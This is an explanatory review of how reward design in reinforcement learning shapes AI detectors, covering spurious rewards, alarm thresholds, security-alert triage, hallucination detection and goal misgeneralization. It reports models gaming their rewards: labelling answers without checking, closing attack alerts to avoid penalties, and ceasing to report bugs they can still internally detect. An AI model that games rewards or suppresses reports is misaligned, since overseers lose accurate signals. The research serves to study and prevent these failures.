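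*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which compares the explanations, the 2025 paper argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. It proposes instead that stronger models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

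The model may also have memorized the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training leads the model to retrieve stored answers.

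Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems, which memorized answers can't fully explain. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general training and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to add more selected, task-focused data. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 and the earlier version gained 0.6. Both versions were rewarded for the same mistakes, so the number of mistakes can't explain why the later version gained more.

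Mao and colleagues report much larger gains, including a run that went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but these are the best of many runs. Choosing the best run by its test score uses the correct answers, which random rewards don't, so the averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards can do. When they trained with correct rewards, two versions of the model both started at 3.5%, but the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%, so the starting score didn't show how much each version could gain.

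Researchers have not settled whether the reward teaches a new skill or strengthens an existing one, but a higher score alone does not show that the model learned the intended skill. A fake-face detector's accuracy might rise after training because it now looks at each part of the picture before answering, which it could already do. To measure how much the labels contributed, its designers could train a second copy with random rewards and try better prompts on the model as it was before this training. If either one produces most of the gain, the labels taught the detector little about fakes.

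### Lucky guesses

Detection has a further problem, which is that a detector can easily guess a yes-or-no verdict. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split the probability p of a right answer into two parts:

p = r + (1 − r)g

Here r is the probability that the model reaches the right answer by reasoning, and g is the probability that it gets the right answer some other way when its reasoning fails. Suppose r is 0.2. If the question has many possible answers, g is close to zero and nearly every right answer comes from reasoning. With four options, g is 0.25, p is 0.4 and half the right answers are guesses. With a yes-or-no verdict, g is 0.5, p is 0.6 and two-thirds of the right answers are guesses.

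GRPO gives a lucky guess the same advantage as any other right answer, so it also reinforces the text before the guess. If the detector writes "the left ear is blurred" and then correctly answers "fake", that remark becomes more likely even if the ear is sharp.

On a multiple-choice test with five options, Wang and colleagues estimated that guesses made up 53.4% of an untrained model's right answers. The starting model in *ClueAegis* was right about 58% of the time on real and AI-made images. By the same formula, guesses would make up about 73% of its right answers if each guess had an even chance of being right. For the trained detector, which was right 97.5% of the time, the share would be about 2.5%. But the formula counts everything above chance as reasoning, including shortcuts, so a detector that only checked whether an image was square could also appear to reason extremely well.

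Lucky guesses do less harm than these shares suggest, because training also makes unlucky guesses less likely. In the yes-or-no example, the average reward is 0.6. A reasoned answer earns 1, while a guess earns 0.5 on average, so over enough samples training favours reasoning. The difference is harder to learn when the reasoning is unreliable. If it leads to the right verdict only 55% of the time, it earns an average of 0.05 more than guessing, and random variation in groups of eight or 16 can easily obscure the difference.

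Wang and colleagues' remedy, SignBalance, gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and sets the wrong answers' advantages so that the group's total is still zero. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −0.33, whereas GRPO would give +1.73 and −0.58. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on eight benchmarks, four of which had a small set of possible answers.

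SignBalance averaged 36.61%, compared with 34.24% for GRPO and 36.27% for DAPO, the GRPO variant that replaces unanimous groups. SignBalance scored about six points higher than GRPO on the multiple-choice tests AQuA and SAT-Math, but three points lower on MATH-500, which has open-ended answers. The SAT-Math percentages are consistent with a test of only 64 questions, which would make the gain there four questions. With a three-billion-parameter model and a different set of tests, SignBalance's lead over GRPO shrank to about one point.

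SignBalance is also unlikely to work by separating reasoning from guessing. It multiplies all the GRPO advantages in a group by the same number, the square root of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a correct, reasoned answer to the same question. The method gives less weight to questions with few right answers and more to those with many, which may help for other reasons. Wang and colleagues did not test it on yes-or-no detection.

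### Learning to check its own answers

Pan and colleagues trained models to solve a mathematics problem and then, in the same output, label their solution "Correct" or "Incorrect". This labelling is a form of error detection. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct solution labelled "Correct" and 0.5 for one labelled "Incorrect". For a wrong solution, it received 0.25 if it chose the label "Incorrect" and nothing otherwise.

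Early in training, the models labelled almost everything "Correct". As they solved more problems, that label was right more often, so their checking score rose even though they were not really checking. Pan and colleagues call this *free-riding*. Later, progress in solving slowed, and the models could earn much more reward only by spotting their own errors. Their checking score then began to rise faster than their solving score, which the team calls *forced learning*.

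The training curves fit this account, but the reward alone may not explain the first stage. A model that can't tell its good solutions from its bad ones earns more by always answering "Incorrect" until it solves a third of the problems. The largest model may have passed that point before training began, since it already solved 38.3% of MATH-500, a similar test. The two smaller models had trouble with the output format, so Pan and colleagues first fine-tuned them briefly on correct responses from the largest model's training run. Those examples may have taught them to prefer "Correct". Strongly preferring that label makes the second stage harder to start, because a model that always answers "Correct" never earns the reward for spotting an error.

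Checking accuracy must also be compared with the score from giving the same answer every time. The table makes this comparison for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The last column gives the score for always answering "Correct" or always answering "Incorrect", whichever is higher.

| Benchmark | Solutions that were right | Labels that were right | Best constant label |
|---|---|---|---|
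| MATH-500 | 56.8% | 81.0% | 56.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4% | 81.9% | 77.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.6% | 83.1% | 69.4% |
| Minerva | 18.7% | 61.4% | 81.3% |

The model had clearly learned to check solutions to problems like those it trained on, since it scored 24 points higher on MATH-500 than it would have by giving every solution the same label. Its most impressive score, 91.7% on AIME, was slightly lower than it would have got by answering "Incorrect" every time, and on Minerva it did much worse than that baseline.

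The gap between the checking and solving scores was smaller in larger models. Pan and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned much of the skill before reinforcement learning began. But a model that solves more problems also has fewer errors to find, which leaves less room for a gap. On MATH-500, the seven-billion-parameter model solved 77.4% of the problems and labelled 88.3% of its answers correctly, about half of the possible improvement over labelling every answer "Correct". The smallest model achieved slightly more than half, so these figures don't show that the larger one needed less training to check its work.

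## How do the rewards for hits and false alarms set the alarm threshold?

Pan and colleagues' models could get more reward by labelling every solution "Incorrect" as long as they solved fewer than a third of the problems. The one-third cutoff follows from the sizes of the rewards, and the same calculation gives the best alarm threshold for any detector with a yes-or-no verdict.

### The calculation

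Suppose a hit pays a, a false alarm costs b, a miss costs c and a correct silence pays d. If the target is present with probability p, the average rewards are

alarm: pa − (1 − p)b

silence: (1 − p)d − pc

The alarm earns more when p(a + c) is greater than (1 − p)(b + d), which means

p > (b + d) / (a + b + c + d)

The reward for a correct verdict exceeds the reward for a wrong one by a + c when the target is present and by b + d when it is absent. Adding 1 to the reward for a hit or to the penalty for a miss raises a + c by 1, so both changes have the same effect on the threshold.

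The face detector earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so its threshold is 1/2. If the reward for a false alarm drops to −8, the threshold rises to 9/10. If the reward for a miss drops to −8 instead, the threshold falls to 1/10. In Pan's reward, the alarm is the label "Incorrect". A hit earned 0.25 and a miss earned 0, while a correct silence earned 1 and a false alarm earned 0.5. A false alarm therefore earned 0.5 less than a correct silence, so b is −0.5. The threshold is 0.5/(0.25 + 0.5), or two-thirds, so "Incorrect" was the better label as long as more than two-thirds of the solutions were wrong.

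Reward training on verdicts builds the threshold into the model, while supervised training lets the designers set it afterward. Suppose the model can't tell the photographs in a set apart, 30% of them are fake, and it answers "fake" with probability q. Under the 1-or-0 reward, raising q changes the average reward at a rate of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, whatever q is, so training keeps pushing q down until the detector calls all of these photographs real. Supervised training stops at q = 0.3, where the average log-loss is lowest, and the designers can apply any threshold to that probability. If they later change how much each kind of error counts, they have to retrain the reward-trained detector.

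Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the sizes of the payoffs for a yes-or-no detector. The threshold is therefore 1/2 for any payoffs that favour the right verdict. Designers can move it by leaving out the division, multiplying one class's advantages after the division, or changing the mix of training examples. For example, showing each fake three times as often lowers the threshold to 1/4.

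### Caution and skill

*Signal detection theory* separates how readily a detector reports a target from how well it can tell targets from other inputs. Suppose the face detector computes a score for each photograph. Scores for real faces average 0, scores for fakes average 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"), here 2. The detector reports a fake when the score is above a cut-off, which is set separately. With a cut-off of 1, it catches 84% of the fakes and raises a false alarm on 16% of the real faces. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses, and only a larger d′ can reduce both.

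The best cut-off depends on the payoffs and on the *prevalence* π, the share of inputs that contain the target. A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more common that score is among fakes than among real faces. The alarm pays when

likelihood ratio > (b + d)/(a + c) × (1 − π)/π

With equal payoffs, if half the faces are fake, the right-hand side is 1 and the best cut-off is 1. If only 1% are fake, the right-hand side is 99 and the best cut-off rises to 3.3. The same detector now catches fewer than 10% of the fakes. It is 99.05% accurate, but as Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) point out in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, a model that never raises the alarm is 99% accurate at this prevalence and finds nothing.

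Lowering the cut-off to 1 brings the hits back to 84%, at a price. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, depends on prevalence as well as on the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f:

precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

At 1% prevalence this gives about 5%, so about 19 alarms in 20 are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs of the errors, which are the subject of *cost-sensitive learning*. Bulgakov and Turchin work out these costs for predicting events such as cardiac arrests in hospital, which occur in roughly 1% to 4% of adult admissions. Suppose a preventive treatment costs a fraction k of what the event costs and works with probability e. Their cost formula implies that treatment is worthwhile when the patient's risk is above k/e. If a treatment costs 2% as much as the event and works half the time, it is worth giving at a risk above 4%, even though most patients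 who receive it would have been fine without it.

Rare targets also leave reward training with little to learn from. Suppose 1% of the photographs are fake, the detector answers "fake" 1% of the time, and each group contains eight answers to the same photograph. Then only about eight groups in 10,000 contain a hit.

### A reward for closing security alerts

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used unequal rewards to train a detector on a simulation of a large company's computer systems. The simulation includes 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them. Software combines suspicious events into alerts. A language model reads each alert, with up to 25 of the events behind it, and labels it "malicious", "benign" or "needs review". It also gives a confidence score and cites events as evidence. A "benign" verdict with a confidence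 of at least 0.7 closes the alert without an analyst seeing it. Closing an attack alert is therefore a miss, and leaving a harmless one open is a false alarm.

The model has four billion parameters. It first had one epoch of supervised training, meaning one pass through the labelled alerts. GRPO followed, with eight answers to each of 320 alerts and these rewards for the verdict:

| Verdict | Alert is an attack | Alert is harmless |
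|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Benign | −1 | +1 |

The reward also rose by up to 0.5 for citing events from the attack and fell by up to 1 for citing events that weren't in the evidence.

If the alert is an attack with probability p, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it to review earns 0.5p, so closing earns more when p is below 0.4. Labeling it "malicious" earns 1.5p − 0.5, which is better than review only when p is above 0.5. A model that maximized this reward would close an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack. Lowering the threshold for review to 5% would require a penalty of 18.5, instead of 1, for closing an attack.

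Canale left ten attack types out of training. Four of them produce alerts that reach the model, and those four supplied 83 test alerts. The other test alerts were 170 on attack types seen in training and 159 on harmless activity. All six GRPO runs started from the model trained for one supervised epoch. The table shows the share of each kind of alert that the models closed.

| Training | Held-out attacks | Familiar attacks | Harmless |
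|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised epoch | 36.1% | 10.6% | 89.3% |
| Two supervised epochs | 13.3% | 2.4% | 88.7% |
| GRPO, run 1 | 85.5% | 33.5% | 98.7% |
| GRPO, run 2 | 56.6% | 14.1% | 95.0% |
| GRPO, run 3 | 67.5% | 17.1% | 94.3% |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 71.1% | 17.1% | 95.0% |
| Run 2 with five-fold penalty | 43.4% | 13.5% | 96.2% |
| Run 3 with five-fold penalty | 69.9% | 17.6% | 96.2% |

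Every model trained with GRPO closed more alerts of all three kinds than the model it started from. By contrast, a model given a second supervised epoch closed fewer attack alerts than before and almost as many harmless ones.

GRPO also had the opposite effect, making the model more cautious, when training included all the attack types. The supervised model wrongly closed 26.9% of the attack alerts, and GRPO reduced this to 15.6% in a single run. The share of harmless alerts it closed fell slightly, from 98.1% to 96.9%. Canale suggests that GRPO may move a model towards the level of caution that the reward favours, whether the model starts above or below that level, but says that these runs don't establish this.

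Converting the percentages to d′ gives this idea some support. For familiar attacks, d′ was 2.5 after one supervised epoch and between 2.5 and 2.9 after the GRPO runs. When training covered all types, it was 2.7 before GRPO and 2.9 after. GRPO therefore changed the model's caution more than its ability to tell familiar attacks from harmless activity, whereas the second supervised epoch raised d′ to 3.2. For held-out attacks, d′ fell from 1.6 to between 1.1 and 1.5 in five of the six runs, so a change in caution probably doesn't explain all the damage. These values are rough because the conversion assumes bell-shaped scores and because very few harmless alerts stayed open.

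### Did the reward cause the closures?

Canale hypothesizes that GRPO trained the model to close alerts below the 0.4 threshold, and that the model gives unfamiliar attacks the lowest probabilities. Canale could not check those probabilities because every trained model output a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, the same number that appeared in all the supervised examples.

Another problem with the hypothesis is that a threshold of 0.4 should lead to fewer closures than a threshold of 0.5, which is where a supervised model closes alerts if it has learned accurate probabilities and gives its more probable verdict. The hypothesis can still hold if the supervised model was unusually cautious, and it may have been, since it closed only 89% of harmless alerts, compared with 98% for the model trained on all types. GRPO may instead have made the model rely more on cues that the new attacks lack.

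As a test, Canale raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5. Closing then earns 1 − 6p, so the threshold should fall to 1/6.5, or about 0.15. The share of held-out attacks wrongly closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in the other. This mixed result is partly due, again, to GRPO's division, which cancels out the size of the penalty in any group that contains only closures and reviews. In addition, only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run produced an update, because the supervised model already earned close to the maximum reward.

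The evidence comes from one author and one simulator, and the held-out results depend heavily on one kind of attack. In 56 of the 83 alerts, someone uses emergency access rights when there is no emergency. The one-epoch supervised model closed 25 of these 56 alerts and five of the other 27. The increase in closures is consistent across the six runs, but its cause is uncertain.

Canale also tried the small models at the end of a complete pipeline, where fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. The rules protected 102 of the detected attacks whatever the model answered, which left 25 to the model. The one-epoch supervised model let through 2.2 false positives a day and lost 15 of the 25 attacks by closing every alert for them. A GRPO model let through 7.5 a day and lost four, and a two-epoch supervised model let through 10.2 and lost none.

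### Finding invented passages

In the triage reward, a designer chose each payoff. An imbalance can also arise from a standard measure of quality. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained a detector to mark the passages of a summary or answer that its source text doesn't support. They rewarded it with span F1, which combines precision and recall:

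F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of marked characters that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported characters that the detector marked. If the detector marks 40 characters, including all 20 unsupported ones, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. For a text with no hallucination, an empty answer earns 1 and any marking earns 0.

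An empty answer to a clean text always gets the full reward, but marking a hallucination usually gets less than 1, because the full reward requires marking the exact passage. If the detector averages an F1 of f on texts with hallucinations, marking has a higher expected reward than an empty answer only when the probability of a hallucination is above 1/(1 + f). At f = 0.5, the threshold is 67%.

GRPO's division changes this figure without removing the imbalance. Suppose the detector gives eight answers about a text with a hallucination. Four are empty, two mark the right passage with an F1 of 0.8, and two mark the wrong one and earn 0. The answers that mark something get an average advantage of +0.58, and the empty ones get −0.58. If the answers for a clean text are also half empty, the empty ones get +1 and the others get −1. The clean text therefore has about 1.7 times as much influence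 as the one with the hallucination, which puts the threshold at 63%.

Su and colleagues multiply the advantages on clean texts by 0.5 after the division, a method they call class-aware policy optimization (CAPO). In the example, this lowers the threshold to 46%. Lowering the reward for a correct empty answer would not lower the threshold, because the division would cancel the change.

In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) later compared the same methods on another model. Both teams used RAGTruth, a collection of generated texts in which people marked the hallucinations. Su's figures are averages over three kinds of text, while Dong's are for all the texts together.

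| Team and model size | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, 7 billion | Supervised | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| | GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| | CAPO | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| Dong and colleagues, 4 billion | Supervised | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| | GRPO | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| | CAPO | 62.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 |

Both detectors raised alarms more readily when trained with CAPO than with GRPO, which increased recall and lowered precision. In Dong's experiment these two effects nearly cancelled, so F1 rose by only 0.2 points. When Dong and colleagues tested only whether the models could tell if a text contained any hallucination, the supervised model had the highest F1, at 84.7, compared with 84.0 for GRPO and 83.9 for CAPO.

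Dong's own method, SOPO, achieves a precision of 67.3 and a recall of 59.8, both better than with GRPO, so it does more than change how cautious the detector is. During training, a larger model comments on the detector's faulty reasoning and asks a guiding question without revealing the answer, and the detector tries again.

Su and colleagues describe their GRPO model's growing tendency to give empty answers as reward hacking, because recall fell during training. But the model still ended with a better F1 than the supervised one and about the same recall. It had come to flag too few hallucinations for a team that cares about missing them, although it was a better detector by F1, the measure the team had chosen.

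### Rewarding a stated probability

Training a detector to report accurate probabilities doesn't require a threshold, but the reward has to be a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of photograph are fake. The table compares the negative Brier score with a simpler reward, 1 minus the size of the error.

| Reported probability of "fake" | Average Brier reward | Average simple reward |
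|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.58 |
| 100% | −0.30 | 0.70 |

The Brier reward is highest when the detector reports the true figure, 70%, but the simple reward is highest when it reports 100%, so training with the simple reward would lead the detector to report too high a figure.

Training a detector on the Brier score gives equal weight to every alarm threshold. If the penalty is t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss, the detector's threshold is t. When the detector reports a probability q that a face is fake, its average penalty over all t from 0 to 1 is q²/2 if the face is real and (1 − q)²/2 if it is fake, which is half the Brier score. The team can therefore choose a threshold when it knows how serious each kind of error is.

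Choosing a proper scoring rule does not guarantee accurate probabilities. In the *AlphaBet* experiments, GRPO's division pushed the reported probabilities towards 0% and 100% under two different proper scoring rules. Models without such training can also be poor at stating their confidence. Canale measured a Brier score of 0.25 for the stated confidence of Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small commercial model, which is the same score it would get by stating 50% every time. The larger Gemini 4 scored better, at 0.18.

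Canale proposes calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, instead of taking it from the model's text, and calibrating it on held-out alerts. This has not been tested. It may work better for a supervised model, because rewards for verdicts tend to push these probabilities towards 0 or 1 even when the evidence is mixed.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can also decline to answer. A common reward pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p), which is above zero when

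p > λ/(1 + λ)

The model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 1, more than 75% sure if λ is 3, and more than 90% sure if λ is 9. With no penalty, guessing always earns at least as much as declining. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) traces this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow and tests it on school mathematics problems, 70% of which the starting model solved.

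If the model treated all the problems alike, it should have stopped answering once λ exceeded 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, but it kept answering in the one run with λ at about 3. In both runs with λ at about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. The rewards trained it to decline problems in general, whereas a model that could tell which problems it would solve should have kept answering the easy ones.

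### When silence always pays

Bottman and Oblomkov mainly study reward schemes that reward one verdict without checking it. Suppose a model looks for faulty programs. If it answers "correct", it always receives a reward of s. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input meant to make the program fail. A checker runs the program on that input, and the model receives r if the program fails. Tests can't prove that a program has no bugs, so a real scheme based on tests would also reward "correct" on any faulty program that passed them. Bottman and Oblomkov call the answer "correct" on a faulty program a bluff.

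Let v be the share of the model's bug reports on faulty programs that include a working input. If a program is faulty with probability p, reporting a bug earns pvr on average and answering "correct" earns s. The alarm threshold is therefore s/(vr). If vr is smaller than s, the threshold is above 1, and answering "correct" earns more even when the program is certain to be faulty.

Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predict that a model will keep reporting targets if vr/s is above 1 at the start of training. They tested this in seven conditions, using two models for code, several versions of a model for logic puzzles, and the mathematics model. In every run that started above 1, the model still reported more than 20% of the targets at the end. The exact switching point is less certain, particularly for code, where each model stopped reporting at a ratio of 0.95 and kept reporting at 2. They also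 left out GRPO's division, which would move the switching point.

Some runs avoided collapse at ratios slightly below 1 because v rose during training. In the logic puzzles, the model decides whether a statement follows from given rules, and it has to justify its answer when the statement doesn't. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs first reported fewer of these cases, then recovered to reporting between 68% and 85% of them. The success rate of the model's justifications had risen from 77% to about 87%, enough to make reporting worthwhile again. Four control runs rewarded reports at random, at the starting success rate, so better justifications didn't increase the reward, and all four runs collapsed.

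Correct programs teach the model to answer "correct", and at first this also makes it more likely to call faulty programs correct. At a ratio of 1.25, both code models nearly stopped reporting bugs and were still recovering when training ended. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one of them only on faulty programs, it reported 92% of the bugs after ten steps, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But by step 30, it was calling every correct program buggy.

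A very generous reward for bug reports causes false alarms. At a ratio of 2, the code models accepted 79% and 78% of the correct programs after training, about as many as before. At a ratio of 3, they accepted only 45% and 52%, in one run each. Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted a limit of about 2.2, based on how strongly training on faulty programs changed the verdicts on correct ones. The threshold formula gives a similar limit of 2, because half the programs were faulty and a model that couldn't tell faulty programs from correct ones would do best to call everything buggy above that ratio.

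One remedy is to begin with a generous reward and reduce it once the model's reports become more reliable. On the harder logic puzzles, the model ended up reporting 78% to 82% of the targets in three runs with this schedule, compared with 20% to 47% in three runs that used the lower reward from the start.

The models that the reward had trained to stop reporting could still tell the cases apart internally. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize the puzzles whose statement doesn't follow. They then applied it to ten models that had collapsed. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But its scores had shifted, so at the original cut-off it misclassified 55% to 98% of the targets.

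## Why can a detector be right in training and wrong on new cases?

A reward depends only on the answers a detector gives to its training inputs. If two rules give the same answers on all of those inputs, they earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour the rule the designers intended. A detector can therefore learn a shortcut even when the labels are correct and the verifier makes no mistakes.

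### Two rules with the same reward

In the earlier training set, every fake face is square and every real photograph is oblong. If the fakes also have small faults, such as earrings that don't match, one possible rule is to call a face fake if it has a fault, and another is to call it fake if the image is square.

| Photograph | Truth | Fault | Shape | Reward for fault rule | Reward for shape rule |
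|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fake | Yes | Square | 1 | 1 |
| Training | Real | No | Oblong | 1 | 1 |
| New | Fake | Yes | Oblong | 1 | 0 |
| New | Real | No | Square | 1 | 0 |

A million more photographs like the first two would not distinguish between the rules. Which rule the detector learns depends on the starting model and on how easily it picks up each cue.

We can model this by giving the detector two weights, u for faults and v for shape, instead of one adjustable number. Suppose the signal for shape inside the model is three times as strong as the signal for faults. A square face with a fault then scores u + 3v, an oblong face without one scores −u − 3v, and the probability of answering "fake" is 1 / (1 + e^−score). Each update changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its cue, so v grows three times as fast as u. If both start at zero, they might reach u = 0.5 and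 v = 1.5. The detector is then right 99.3% of the time on every training photograph. But a new fake with an oblong face scores u − 3v = 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the detector calls it fake only 1.8% of the time.

A different starting model could end up with a different rule after the same training. If u started at 5 and v at 0, the detector would already be right 99.3% of the time. The updates would be tiny, so it would keep catching oblong fakes for a long time. Supervised training doesn't remove the problem, because log-loss changes the size of the updates but not the ratio between the two weights.

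### Shortcuts, wrong goals and faulty rewards

*Goal misgeneralization* is the equivalent of a shortcut for an agent that acts over many steps. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) use the term for an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. They distinguish this from a failure of skill, in which the agent does nothing sensible. The two failures are harder to tell apart in a detector that gives one verdict, since a wrong verdict looks the same in both cases.

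Reward hacking has a different cause, which is that training rewards behaviour the developers don't want. OpenAI's researchers would have seen this if they had checked the boat-racing agent's training runs by hand, and more races under the same scoring rules wouldn't have fixed it. The face team would agree with every reward if it checked its training answers, so a stricter verifier can't help.

### The agent and the coin

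Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The levels varied in training, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. But it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it had probably learned a little about coins as well.

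In another test, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices are consistent with the training reward, because colour and shape had always occurred together. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

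In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But a maze agent that had learned to head for the top right corner, where the cheese was, kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

Researchers have since developed training methods to reduce *goal misgeneralization*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that the wrong goal survives training when situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare. If 2% of the face team's photographs broke the link between shape and fault, the shape rule would still earn an average reward of 0.98, compared with 1 for the fault rule. The paper proposes training on *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the policy gets. The shape rule has a regret of 0 on ordinary photographs and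 1 on the exceptions, so a method that prioritizes high regret would show the detector more exceptions. The method needs a way to find or generate these exceptions, which is easier in a game than in a collection of photographs.

### A malware detector that learned the build tools

Canale found the same kind of shortcut in supervised malware detectors. One detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Canale trained it on Windows programs from a collection of 184,103 files and measured its *AUC*, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. MalConv reached 0.999993 and caught 99.92% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

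Canale had kept one family of harmless programs out of training, all built with the same *toolchain*, the set of tools that turns source code into a program. Against these files, MalConv's AUC fell to 0.958, and it detected no malware at any false-alarm target of 1% or below. It gave 18% of the harmless files a score above 0.999, which leaves almost no range of thresholds that would let them through and still catch malware. A version that reads whole files, instead of only the first two megabytes, had an AUC of 0.947, so the unread bytes did not cause the drop.

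A second model, which uses structural features of the file instead of raw bytes, kept an AUC of 0.9996 and caught 99.2% of the malware. But Canale's tests on Mac programs suggest that structural features aren't always reliable. In the training period, 65% of the malware was in a format that bundles versions for two kinds of processor, and none of the harmless programs were. A model that read only the file headers reached an AUC of 0.999 in validation, but its AUC was 0.54 on the newest two weeks of files, when only 17% of the malware used that format.

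The near-perfect scores should have raised suspicion anyway. On the Windows files, just counting how often each byte value occurs gave an AUC of 0.990. When such a crude cue almost separates the two classes, a high score is weak evidence that a detector has learned what makes software malicious.

### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

Some researchers believe that reinforcement learning is less prone to this problem. The best-known evidence comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compares it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained a model on a card game in which it must combine four cards to make 24, with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10. Then they changed the values to 11, 12 and 13 and stated the new rule in the prompt. Under the new rule, the model's success rate was 11.5% before training, 15.0% after reinforcement learning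 and 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning. They also trained a model on a text-based street navigation task with compass directions, then tested it with "left" and "right" instead. The share of correct steps in this test rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning.

In this method, the model could revise its answer several times after feedback from the verifier, which most detectors can't do. With ten rounds of checking, reinforcement learning improved performance on the card game's new rule by 5.99 points, but with one round the gain was only 0.48 points. Reinforcement learning also failed entirely without an initial supervised stage, and it couldn't fix a model that had already had too much supervised training.

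Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace the failures of supervised training to a shortcut in the training data. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, every training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", so the model could succeed without using that part of the prompt. When the test prompts gave the moves new names, such as 1 to 4, success fell to zero. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, a Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzle but was still answering with the old names.

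They fixed this by giving the moves random names in each training example. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates on Sokoban.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Renamed moves | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19–64% |
| Supervised, answers only, varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 9–53% |
| Supervised, with reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97–100% | 40–74% |
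| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 10–36% |

Varying the names fixed only the problem with names. For harder puzzles, the model also needed examples with written reasoning. Those examples came from another model that had been trained on the task with reinforcement learning, so the comparison isn't purely between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the supervised model close to its starting point, as reinforcement learning tends to do. This helped with renamed moves, but less than varying the names did.

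Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, studied models trained on worked mathematics solutions and tested on other subjects. Performance on those subjects often fell at first, then recovered and passed the starting level, so stopping early can make supervised training look worse than it is. After eight passes through the solutions, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a graduate-level science test rose from 44.1% to 63.3%. With lower-quality solutions, it fell to 38.4%. Weaker models gained little and tended to copy the length of the solutions without the useful habits in them. The training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

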